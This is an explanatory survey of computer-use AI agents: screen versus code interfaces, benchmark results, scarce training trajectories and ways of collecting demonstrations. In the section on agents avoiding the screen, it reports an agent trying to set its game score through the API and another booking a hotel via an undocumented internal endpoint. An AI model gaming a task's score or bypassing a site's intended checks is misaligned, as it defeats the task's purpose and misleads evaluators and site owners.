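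If anything, the estimate was low. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a test of two programming agents, Codex and Claude Code, that ran inside the OSWorld-Verified machines without any special means of controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. After an audit of the results, these figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models scored about 78% when they worked from screenshots. A high OSWorld score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with the screen than it seems, unless the tester blocked the agent's access to the terminal.

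XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, found the same pattern on the 108 much longer tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Every model received screenshots, yet GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with an underlying structured interface and worse when a requirement appeared only in the visible workflow. Opus 4.7 more reliably preserved information held in the interface.

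With only one run per model, and models that differ in ability as well as style, these profiles can't show that either style is better. The same caution applies to MiniMax M3, a weaker model that switched between code and screen the most and scored zero on 45% of its runs. XLANG Lab suggests that switching can itself cause failure, but a model may also switch because it is already failing.

### Comparisons with the task held constant

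In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. They gave screen agents and command-line agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting states and checks on the result, and allowed each agent only its own kind of action. The command-line agents relied on "skills", prepared sets of commands for each application. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. When the researchers filled gaps in the skills, the command-line figure rose to 69.3%.

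The command-line agents lost at first largely because they lacked commands, rather than because the models couldn't use them. But the checks on the results guided which commands were added. The 69.3% therefore reflects what code can do once somebody has worked out which commands the tasks need, and in an unfamiliar program somebody would still have to do that work.

Aggarwal and Welleck ran a similar comparison on visual tasks. They built software for four research competitions, including one on finding a destination in a 3D scene and one on outlining moving objects in a video. The same model, from Google's Gemini Flash series, operated the software both with mouse and keyboard and through a text API. The scores were never more than four points apart, and the screen scored higher in two of the four competitions. Code helps less with these tasks than with a spreadsheet because much of the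 work is visual. Even so, Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to perform equally well through either interface on tasks in general, though perhaps not equally efficiently.

The office results fit that expectation. If strong models succeed about as often on the screen as through code, the case for code depends on price, speed and ease of checking.

### Software that code can't reach

Working through code requires an interface that code can use, which the old and closed programs in the reach argument lack. Sun said such programs are often hard even for ordinary employees to use, and some companies now write a different kind of skill, instructions that teach a model to operate the old screens.

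Other programs give an agent only partial access through code. Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so an agent can't read the spreadsheet grid from the page's source. Wang and colleagues list similar gaps in accessibility trees. A tree may have no entry for parts of a window that a program draws in its own way. It may also leave out rows of a long list that the program hasn't displayed yet, so an agent that relied on the tree alone would conclude that those rows didn't exist.

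Nobody appears to have measured how much computer work has no programmatic interface. Li's 80% is an impression. He claims that coding agents handle roughly 80% of "the most common, predictable, API-accessible tasks", which excludes tasks without an API, though the sceptics he quotes apply the figure to all important tasks. The closest thing to a count is in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which reports that 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, name graphical software as the main tool. But graphical software often has an API too, and the benchmark's designers chose the tasks, so 34% isn't the share of people's computer work that lacks an API.

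To properly estimate how much computer work can't be done through code, researchers would have to record what employees in many occupations do on their computers and then check, program by program, which of those steps an outside agent could carry out by command. No one has done this yet, so both sides' estimates are guesses.

### Whether agents avoid the screen because they are bad at it

Steelman Labs, which builds screen-operating models, argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that agents resort to code because they can't operate the screen well enough. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It injected JavaScript into the page to read the site's source, found the internal address to which the booking form sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. Filling in a form is much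 simpler than reverse-engineering a website, so Steelman Labs concludes that an agent with good control of the interface would just fill in the form and save its reasoning for the rest of the task.

As evidence, Steelman Labs cites WebGames, a set of simple browser challenges that require the reaction time and hand control of an ordinary website user. People complete more than 95% of them, while models complete far fewer. The company says bigger models and more tokens don't narrow the gap.

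The shortcuts can also defeat the purpose of a task. In another case from OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game and instead tried to set its score to 150 through the API. The hotel booking is less clear-cut, since the guest gets the room either way. But the site's owner never intended anyone to book like that, and a direct request might skip a warning or check on the page. Steelman Labs warns of such side effects, which are much more of a concern with undocumented internal addresses than with an API that a company publishes for outside use.

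Steelman Labs argued in July that code works better because agents control the interface poorly, but this has since become harder to defend as a general explanation. In the office tests, five models lost nothing to clicking or typing errors, yet code still cut costs by half or more for the leading models. Even an agent that clicked perfectly would have the same reason to use a script for a thousand spreadsheet cells. The argument holds up better when the screen keeps changing, as in a game or with a moving pop-up, because an agent that has to study a screenshot before it clicks may act too late. Steelman Labs proposes giving the clicking to a separate, faster model. Few tasks in current tests have such screens, though. In OSWorld 2.0, only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing screen.

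### Why current agents mix both

A run recorded in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that can use both code and the screen, shows the practical reason for working through code. Claude Opus 4.7 had to change a series of Linux desktop settings and produce three pieces of visual evidence. It opened the settings editor with a command, changed the first settings by clicking, and used the command line to confirm that a click had taken effect. It then decided that clicking through the remaining ten settings would be wasteful and changed them by command. It returned to the screen to produce the evidence.

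Earlier hybrid agents divided this work between several models. Wang and colleagues describe how an orchestrator in CoAct-1 assigned each part of a task either to a programmer or to an operator of the graphical interface. Newer designs let one model choose at every step. According to *OpenGCUA* (2026), letting the model choose between a click and a command was enough to improve both success and efficiency over working on the screen alone. *OS-Helix* (2026) also builds this choice into training, using environments, trajectories and rewards designed for an agent that can click or run code. It treats the two as complementary ways of changing the same digital state.

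Wang and colleagues' system, Hybrid Computer Use, lets an agent act on named elements of the accessibility tree as well as through code and the screen. The agent can act on several elements at a time and receives a list of what changed. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of the tasks with this system at $22.67 per task, compared with 31.4% at $28.43 in the benchmark's official results.

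The researchers also removed one part of the agent at a time, using GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld. Without the accessibility tools, the score fell by 2.8 points. Without the screen, it stayed about the same, at 66.1% against 65.6%, but the agent needed 12% more steps. This is good evidence for critics of working through the screen, though Epoch AI found that many of those tasks never needed much clicking.

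Models given the same options use them very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94% of its desktop calls, leaving aside the code it ran, while GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tree for 80%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 each took only screenshots through the screen and acted through the accessibility tree in 29 to 31% of the tasks where they used the screen at all. In one case, a screenshot confirmed that a field contained a value that the accessibility data had failed to show.

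When an agent mixes interfaces, an action through one can make information from another out of date. For example, a command might open a dialog on top of a button that the agent saw in its last screenshot, and a click at the old coordinates would then land on the dialog. Hybrid Computer Use therefore compares the current arrangement of windows with the last screenshot before every click. If something has moved, it blocks the click and sends the model a new screenshot. This check would not catch outdated content inside a window, such as the budget file that still shows 120 in LibreOffice.

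Commercial agents tend to try their tools in a fixed order. According to AIMultiple, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork uses an MCP connector if there is one, the browser for web pages without an API, and direct screen control only when nothing else works, asking permission for each application. Chakra, a vendor that favours mixed agents, describes how an agent in the workspace app Notion might query a database through the API, set up a view by clicking through the interface, and then update the entries through MCP. Even Li, whose company sells a screen-operating agent, recommends using the terminal where it works and the screen for everything else.

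## Why recordings of computer work are scarce

Whether an agent clicks or writes code, its model has to learn how people get things done with software. Language models had plenty of text to learn from because people had already put it online for other reasons. *How to fully automate software engineering*, by Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice tasks for AI, describes developers as "spoiled by the enormous amount of internet data". A model learns to write by predicting the next word, which is already on the page. A model that learns computer use by imitation has to predict the next click, and web pages contain no record of clicks.

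### Why the web has so few trajectories

Text on the web mostly preserves finished work, as Su pointed out, and screen videos come closer to showing the process. The web holds millions of hours of film editing, programming streams and software lessons, but a video has no log of the mouse and keyboard. Some actions are easy to infer, since a "K" appearing in a text field probably means the user pressed K. A whole paragraph that appears at once is harder to trace, because the user may have copied it several minutes earlier. Good videos are also rare. In *Video2GUI*, Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and kept 4.16 million, less than 1%, as clear software lessons.

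Everyday office work is the richest source of recordings, but it is mostly private. A recording of an insurance clerk's screen would show customers' names and medical details, and the insurer has little reason to release it. Removing the private material can also spoil the recording. According to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a screen-operating model from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, many real workflows depend on the user's own files, history and preferences. Copyright limits even recordings that people are paid to make. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), Nayak, Lin and colleagues had people demonstrate only open-source programs, such as LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Office, so that anyone could use the data.

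Recordings also go out of date when software changes. A recorded click is misleading once a redesign has moved the button, whereas a novel from 1950 still teaches a model good English. *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in phone apps, which developers update often.

Finally, a useful recording needs a stated goal and a judgement of whether the person achieved it. Office workers switch between tasks all day, and a raw recording doesn't mark where one ends and the next begins. In one log from the recorder that Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built in *ShowUI-Aloha*, typing "github" takes up twelve entries, one for each key press and release. Another log shows a double-click at (491, 224), after which Word opens a file called Capitalize.docx. A reader could guess the goal from the file name but couldn't confirm it from a log of keys and clicks. Researchers therefore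 usually pay people to carry out set tasks. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) let their two annotators rewrite a task description afterwards if it no longer matched what they had done.

### The size of public datasets

Most of the figures below come from a comparison by Nayak and colleagues. The PC Agent-E figures come from He and colleagues, and the WildGUI figures come from Xiong and colleagues, who planned to release WildGUI.

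| Year | Dataset | Software | Source of the actions | Trajectories | Size in another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mind2Web | Websites | People | 2,350 | 17,000 screenshots |
| 2023 | AITW | Android phones | Mixed | 715,000 | 4.6 million screenshots |
| 2025 | AgentTrek | Websites | Models | 10,398 | 126,000 screenshots |
| 2025 | OpenCUA | Desktop | People | 22,625 | 421,000 screenshots |
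| 2025 | PC Agent-E | Windows | People, with alternatives from a model | 312 | 27,000 training samples |
| 2026 | ScaleCUA | Several platforms | Mixed | 19,000 | 2 million screenshots |
| 2026 | VideoCUA | Desktop | People | 10,000 | 55 hours of video |
| 2026 | WildGUI | Several platforms | Inferred from video | 12.7 million | 124.5 million screenshots |

These units don't convert directly. To turn trajectories into steps, each of which is one observation with its action, one needs the average length of a trajectory. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Wizard*, collected 10,919 trajectories with an average of 5.03 steps:

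10,919 trajectories × 5.03 steps per trajectory ≈ 54,900 steps

OpenCUA has about 18.6 screenshots per trajectory. At that length, the same 10,919 trajectories would contain about 203,000 steps, nearly four times as many.

Screenshots and training samples don't always correspond to steps either. ScaleCUA has about 105 screenshots for each trajectory, so most of the screenshots probably show single screens captured outside any task. At most about 3,600 of PC Agent-E's 27,000 samples are steps that people took. The rest are alternative actions that a model suggested at the same points.

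Measuring datasets in hours causes the most confusion. Nayak and colleagues equate ScaleCUA's 2 million screenshots with less than 20 hours of video, and Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* likewise puts the largest open dataset at under 20 hours. The calculation treats the screenshots as consecutive video frames at 30 per second, but agents' datasets usually have about one screenshot per action. If each screenshot represented two seconds of work, 2 million would cover about 1,100 hours. The 20-hour figure therefore makes the older data look smaller than it is, although video preserves the movement between actions, which screenshots leave out.

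Companies also hold far more data than they publish. Standard Intelligence has 11 million hours of screen video, 200,000 times as much as VideoCUA, though a model inferred nearly all the actions. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, mentions a training collection of over four million steps.

### Four kinds of shortage

Researchers who say that data is scarce may mean that there are too few trajectories, that they cover too few programs, that the tasks are too short, or that the recordings lack the reasoning of the person doing the task. Papers from 2026 still report all four problems.

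The shortage in the total number of trajectories has eased the most. Liu, Ding and colleagues still describe trajectories as much harder to obtain than ordinary text or images, and Nayak and colleagues want more continuous video of experts. Xiong and colleagues also began by describing a shortage, but they ended with 12.7 million trajectories. Given that number, it is more convincing to say that trajectories produced by people or checked by somebody are scarce than that trajectories are scarce overall.

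Even a large dataset can be repetitive. AITW's 715,000 trajectories cover only 30,378 different instructions, so each instruction appears about 24 times on average. Most large datasets also come from websites and phones, where the software supplies labels for what is on the screen. Nayak and colleagues tested OpenCUA-trained models on 87 desktop programs. The share of predicted clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the person's click ranged from 3.6% to 73.3%, depending on the program. They blame scarce training data, although drawing programs with crowded toolbars would be harder in any case.

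*OS-Wizard* provides more direct evidence. Its trajectories come mainly from specialised desktop programs, such as molecule viewers. Training on them raised the open model Qwen3.5-27B's score from 5.9% to 64.1% on ScienceBoard, which tests the use of scientific software, so the missing data clearly mattered for that model. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 42.0% without this training. Much of the gap had closed by other means, which may have included training on similar data.

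Trajectories are also short. Only 26 of the 312 that He and colleagues collected had more than 15 steps, and none had more than 30. VideoCUA's tasks last 20 seconds on average. Fan and colleagues found that public datasets cluster around short tasks or simple screens, and their own synthetic trajectories for phone apps average only 14.8 steps. This shortage is the furthest of the four from being solved. A two-hour job is 360 times as long as the average VideoCUA recording, and joining 360 unrelated clips would not show how an early mistake affects later work.

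*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that most datasets have no detailed reasoning behind people's actions, or only short explanations. People rarely write down why they click, so researchers ask a model to supply the reasons afterwards. Nayak and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write almost 500 words for each step, and the Qwen-CUA team also used a model to reconstruct the reasoning. These explanations can be useful for training, but they are guesses that fit the click, and they can't recover a reason that never appeared on the screen, such as the accountant's phone call.

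### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) argued that a lack of data would hold computer-use agents back. He was responding to two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user could say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search email and shopping accounts for receipts, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel bet against this for three reasons.

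His first reason was that feedback is slow. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly, and processing screenshots takes more computing power than processing text. His second reason was that developers have no large collection of computer-use data that combines images with text and actions. He borrowed a comparison from Mechanize, that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, however much computing power they had. His third reason was that engineering is slow. Training a model on mathematics and code with checkable answers sounds simple, yet OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, about two years after GPT-4, and computer use is messier and has less data.

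Patel acknowledged that he could be wrong if text already teaches models a lot about how interfaces work, if reinforcement learning needs little data, or if models can build millions of simple interfaces to practise on. He had seen no public evidence that the need for data had suddenly fallen. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

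Later evidence counts against the data argument for short tasks. By August 2026, *Qwen-CUA* reported 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified after practice on about 40,000 tasks, some of them on imitation websites similar to the simple interfaces Patel had doubted. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the model fully completed only 18.5%. That is closer to what Patel expected, and the date he forecast is still more than a year away.

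Developers can partly offset slow feedback by paying for more machines, since 10,000 machines can make 10,000 attempts at once. But the model's updates still happen one after another. Qwen-CUA's final round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 updates. If each update had to wait for new two-hour attempts, the waiting alone would take 83 days. Developers can shorten this by overlapping attempts with updates, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

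Patel does not consider the scarcity of recordings the main obstacle, either. Bricken had said that data on office jobs was easy enough to collect that AI could automate them within five years. Patel replied that even with more data, models would remain poor employees until they could learn on the job. An editor improves over six months by noticing small things, but a model forgets a user's corrections when the session ends.

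### Practice environments, memory and context

Others think developers most need places for agents to practise. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* calls for far more training environments with tasks that a program can score. *Qwen-CUA* similarly argues that an agent's experience can't be more diverse than the software it practises in. Large companies appear to agree. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

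Recordings are still needed alongside environments. The Qwen-CUA team paid people to demonstrate work in Blender and engineering programs, because an agent that learns only at the end whether it succeeded is unlikely to discover expert methods.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel raises a different objection. He observes that people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, training them on Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. His argument leaves out the possibility that practice in enough different programs teaches a model to pick up an unfamiliar one.

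Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with Patel about learning on the job. He calls it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, models already adapt quickly to the information they are given, but hardly anyone gives them the emails, documents and past decisions that a colleague would know. With better memory and access to this material, an unchanged model could do something that looks much like learning. Lambert accepts that no internet-scale data exists for training agents on harder tasks, such as new biological research.

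Some recent work on long tasks supports him. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents' failures there "are not about basic GUI control or coding". *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and improves the harness, which tracks what the model can no longer see and reports what each action did. NorthCUA's harness lets the agent write notes, so it can find the total of overdue invoices in a workbook and still have the figure when it writes the report.

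Notes preserve only what the agent has already found out, so they would not help it display hydrogen bonds in ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, if it had never learned how. This takes one action with the right command and ten through the menus. The agent could look the command up, though, which is why Liu, Ding and colleagues gave tutorials to the models that collected their trajectories.

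## Collecting demonstrations from people

The most direct way to get trajectories is to record people using computers. Skilled workers know steps that tutorials leave out, and they usually finish what they start, so their recordings show methods that work in real software. Zhang and colleagues point out that office workers produce such demonstrations all day as a by-product of their jobs, and ask whether a computer could learn to use software just by watching. Researchers have mostly recorded assigned tasks, but in 2026 Meta tried to record its own employees' ordinary work.

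### From a screen recording to training data

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail. The team, led by XLANG Lab with the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, started with a list of about 200 popular applications and websites. The annotators who made the recordings picked their own tasks from the list, since someone who has never used Photoshop can't demonstrate it well. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

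The recording tool ran in the background on each annotator's own computer. It saved a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard event, and the accessibility tree. One task can produce thousands of raw events, so a program then applied fixed rules to merge them into the kind of actions an agent can take. For the budget spreadsheet, the merging would look roughly like this:

| Raw events | Merged action |
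|---|---|
| Many small mouse movements, then the left button down and up at (412, 236) | Click at (412, 236) |
| Key down and key up for 1, for 5 and for 0 | Type "150" |
| Return down and up | Press Return |
| Ctrl down, S down, S up, Ctrl up | Press Ctrl+S |

A double-click first appears in the log as a single click, so Zhang and colleagues' software deletes the extra single click. It also applies any backspaces, leaving the text the person finally entered.

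Each action then needs a matching screenshot. A frame from the moment of the click already shows the pointer on the button, so a model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer is. The OpenCUA program therefore goes back to the point where the mouse started moving and looks for the last clearly different frame before it.

The recording doesn't include the reasons for the person's actions, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them. Claude first compared the screen before and after each action and judged whether the step was correct, wrong or unnecessary. It then wrote reasoning that could have led to the action, using a screenshot with a red mark where the person had clicked. Finally, it rewrote vague task descriptions and scored the whole trajectory. Wang and colleagues didn't train their model on the steps that Claude judged wrong, but they kept those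 steps in the history so that the reasoning for a later step could mention the mistake and correct it. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, which contain no corrections.

Much of the benefit of these human demonstrations depended on this reasoning, which no person wrote. Training on about 27,000 trajectories of screenshots and actions alone gave a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld. The full recipe, which included the reasoning and general training data, gave 18.5% with about the same number of trajectories. In a narrower test that changed only the style of reasoning, a longer style that checks for errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

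People also checked every task and rated it as rejected, ok, good or excellent. To protect privacy, the tool uploaded nothing until the annotator had reviewed the recording and chosen to submit it. A team member and OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked it for private information. GPT-4o sometimes wrongly flagged a password field that the annotator had left empty. Human reviewers were better at recognizing these false alarms but took longer.

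### The imitation loss

Training on these recordings means adjusting the network to reduce a number called the loss. With θ for the network's adjustable values, and *i*, *o* and *a* again for instruction, observation and action, the loss is:

L(θ) = − Σ log π( *a*ₜ | *i*, *o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ ; θ )

The sum runs over every step *t* of every trajectory, and π is the probability the model gives the recorded action, based on everything up to that point. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the person's click a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave a probability of 0.1. If the data includes written reasoning, the model learns to predict the reasoning as well as the action. The full history is usually too long to fit in the model's context, so the OpenCUA models receive a short description of each earlier action and three screenshots.

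The loss treats only the recorded action as correct. If the person saved the budget with Ctrl+S, the loss penalizes a model that would have clicked the Save button, although both actions save the file. With enough recordings, some people will use the button and the model can learn both methods, but a small dataset may contain only one.

### How small errors grow

A more serious problem appears once the agent acts on its own. The model was trained only on screens that people reached, but it now receives screens that its own actions produced. Suppose the agent clicks B5 instead of B4 and types 150. No demonstrator made that mistake, so the recordings don't show how to undo it, and the agent may continue with the usual sequence and save the file. Each error makes the next screen less familiar, which makes another error more likely. This is known as drift, or compounding error.

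A simple calculation shows why drift is worse in long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of familiar screens and never recovers after the first one. The expected number of wrong steps in a task of *n* steps is then:

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), for *t* from 1 to *n*

This comes to about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 2.0 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. An agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because a model trained on text about software can sometimes undo a mistake.

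Wang and colleagues saw similar effects when they ran one of their models repeatedly on OSWorld, with the randomness in its choices switched off and starting screens that differed only in details such as the date. A single run solved 20.1% of the tasks, but 38.6% were solved in at least one of 16 runs. Across their tests, they traced such differences to causes as small as a forgotten click on "Save". Slow connections and other faults in the test machines also contributed, so drift doesn't explain the whole gap.

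He and colleagues found that an agent can also reach unfamiliar screens when it is allowed more steps. When they raised their agent's limit from 30 steps to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%. The agent often failed to notice that it had finished, so it kept going and undid its own work. Its training trajectories were mostly short, so it had little experience of long tasks or of deciding when to stop.

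Recordings that include mistakes and their corrections reduce drift, but they cover only the mistakes people make. A developer can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on the screens its own errors lead to.

### DeepMind's 2.4 million demonstrations

Google's DeepMind tested that combination on a large scale before general language models became dominant in the field. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, used MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial browser tasks that grew out of World of Bits. The tasks range from clicking a button to booking a flight, and a program scores each attempt.

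The researchers recruited 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and collected over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, or about 6,300 hours of activity. Each demonstration is a whole attempt at a task, and the average one took about nine seconds. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) reused about 1.3 million of the demonstrations and reports roughly three steps in each. If the rest were similar, the full collection would contain around seven million steps.

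The agent learned from the demonstrations and, through reinforcement learning, from its own attempts at the same time, with equal weight on each. Its average score across the tasks matched people's, while agents trained with only one of the two methods did much worse. World of Bits had proposed the same combination in 2017 but had only 17 hours of human data. Humphreys and colleagues conclude that it mainly lacked enough demonstrations. With a thousandth of their data, about six hours, their agent memorised the examples and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Scores kept rising as they added data, up to the full dataset.

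This is good evidence that demonstrations and practice work well together, but weaker evidence about how many demonstrations a developer needs today. DeepMind collected about 23,000 demonstrations per task for a network that had not first been trained on web data and had a vocabulary of 370 words, plus some reserved space for unknown ones. Modern models have already been trained on web data that covers tasks such as booking a flight.

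People had often copied text by highlighting it and dragging it into a field, but the software later used in *From Pixels to UI Actions* couldn't do this. After removing low-scoring attempts, the researchers could convert only 81% of the remaining demonstrations for reuse. Demonstrations are therefore most useful to an agent that can take the same actions as the people who made them.

### AgentNet and the price of a demonstration

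AgentNet, the dataset from *OpenCUA*, has 22,625 trajectories, fewer than DeepMind collected per task on average. They cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A pretrained model needs this variety more than it needs thousands of examples of clicking the same button.

More recordings still helped. When Wang and colleagues increased the Ubuntu data from 3,000 to 10,000 trajectories, the average score on three tests rose by 72% in relative terms. Increasing the Windows and macOS data from 3,000 to 14,000 trajectories raised it by 125%. Their largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the time. Its training data included 8,000 trajectories from other models as well as the human recordings.

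Over six months, 634 people took part, working part-time at about ten tasks an hour. The team reported that annotation cost about $20,000, or roughly 88 cents a trajectory and $9 an hour. Claude's written reasoning added about 60 cents per task, and the whole dataset cost about $32,000.

At that price, a million trajectories would cost about $1.4 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on practice environments, so cost alone can't explain a large company's shortage of simple demonstrations. But an engineer will charge far more than 88 cents to demonstrate a two-hour design task, and AgentNet's prices are a poor guide to the cost of such expert work. Students supplied about 42% of the accepted recordings, and GPT-4o classified only 12.9% of the tasks as needing professional knowledge.

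Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. A model trained to imitate them would learn the slower method, and more recordings like these would only reinforce it.

### Labelled screens and continuous video

Expert recordings can also supply other kinds of training data. For CUA-Suite, Nayak and colleagues asked experts to design tasks they would do in a real job, then recorded them doing these tasks in 87 open-source desktop programs. Annotators took still images from just before each important action, drew a box around every visible element and labelled it. The resulting dataset, GroundCUA, has 56,000 screenshots and more than 3.6 million labelled elements.

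Each GroundCUA screenshot is labeled with the positions of about 64 elements on average, including some that the accessibility tree may omit, whereas each step of a trajectory gives only one position to click. This makes GroundCUA efficient for teaching grounding, the skill of locating elements on the screen, though it doesn't show which element to choose. A small model trained on GroundCUA reached 50.6% on OSWorld-Verified when OpenAI's larger o3 model did the planning.

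VideoCUA, the other main part of the collection, pairs its 55 hours of expert video with a log of every mouse and keyboard event. Developers can use such recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions in videos that have no log.

To find where models go wrong in this software, the researchers had a person check 576 steps predicted by the 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA model. The model chose the right action 85.9% of the time, but when the action needed a position on the screen, it found the right element only 52.4% of the time. In the graphics program Krita, for example, it went to the layers panel on the far right instead of a tool on the left.

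This supports collecting labelled screenshots for specialised desktop programs. The Artificial Analysis tests showed that grounding is less of a problem for newer models in ordinary office software. The case for continuous video is less certain, because Nayak and colleagues have not yet compared training on video with training on screenshots.

### Teaching one task at a time

A demonstration can also guide an agent without any training. In ShowUI-Aloha, a person performs a task once, and a model turns the cleaned recording into written steps. Each step describes the screen, the person's likely intention, the action and the expected result. For example, one step is "Type 'GITHUB' into the search bar", with the expectation that related results will appear. When a user later asks for a similar task, the agent plans from these steps but finds each element on the current screen.

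An agent can follow such a plan even after a button has moved, whereas a recording of exact coordinates would fail. This approach also suits a company's own procedures, since one employee can show the agent how to file an expense claim. Zhang and colleagues tested ShowUI-Aloha on 361 tasks modelled on OSWorld and report a higher success rate than existing agents. The comparison mainly measures the value of human guidance, which the other agents didn't have. It doesn't show that ShowUI-Aloha is better at unfamiliar work. Somebody still has to demonstrate each new kind of task.

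### How few demonstrations are enough

PC Agent-E makes the best-known case that computer-use agents need very little human data. Two people recorded its 312 trajectories in one day, spending about three minutes on each trajectory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the missing reasoning, as in OpenCUA. In a further step called Trajectory Boost, Claude received the person's screen and the history up to each step, and proposed nine other actions. Nobody carried out these actions, but the model learned from them as extra answers.

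The team trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the result and tested it on WindowsAgentArena-V2, a set of 141 Windows tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.9% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 141%. They also trained the same model on other mixtures of data, which makes it possible to separate the contributions:

| Training data added to Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with reasoning written by Claude | 17.2% |
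| 3,120 trajectories produced entirely by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 produced by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with nine alternatives from Claude at each step | 36.0% |

The human trajectories alone raised the score by 2.3 points, and adding alternative actions from Claude, the stronger model, raised it by another 18.8. By this measure, people contributed about 11% of the gain, though Claude wrote the reasoning for their trajectories.

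The score is 26.2% with Claude's own trajectories. It rises to 36.0%, with about the same amount of data, when Claude instead suggests actions on screens that people had reached. Mixing human trajectories with Claude's gave almost no benefit. The people therefore seem to have contributed mainly a reliable path through each task. Each of Claude's suggestions on that path starts from a sensible screen, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the trajectory, as it can when Claude works alone.

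The trained model also did slightly better than its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 32.6%. The difference is about five of the 141 tasks, so it's weak evidence that the trained model is better. The 2.3-point gain from human data is smaller, at about three tasks.

The results also don't show that 312 demonstrations can teach a model new software. He and colleagues examined individual attempts and found that the model had mostly become better at planning and at checking its own work. They didn't see much improvement in its knowledge of programs or in its clicking. It solved two of the 42 LibreOffice tasks, up from none. A few hundred demonstrations may be enough to bring out abilities that a large model already has, but a model that doesn't know where a feature is still has to learn that.

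### Recording employees at work

The recordings in these datasets mostly show people doing tasks for researchers, so they contain few long projects or real company procedures. Meta tried to collect such data through its Model Capability Initiative, which it announced to staff in April 2026. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the initiative's software records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in certain applications, including Gmail. It covered employees in the United States but not in Europe, where privacy and labour laws prevent this kind of tracking.

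A Meta spokesman said that agents for everyday computer tasks need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal Meta announcement that mentioned using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as skills models still lacked. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024, when he ran the data company Scale AI, that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle for many capabilities.

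Teaching agents to use dropdown menus is a weak reason to record thousands of employees, because annotators can demonstrate the menus for a dollar or two. But only workplace recording captures how someone carries a project through a week of emails, meetings and half-finished documents. Such recordings would be more useful than menu demonstrations for building the agents that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described in a memo, which would "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

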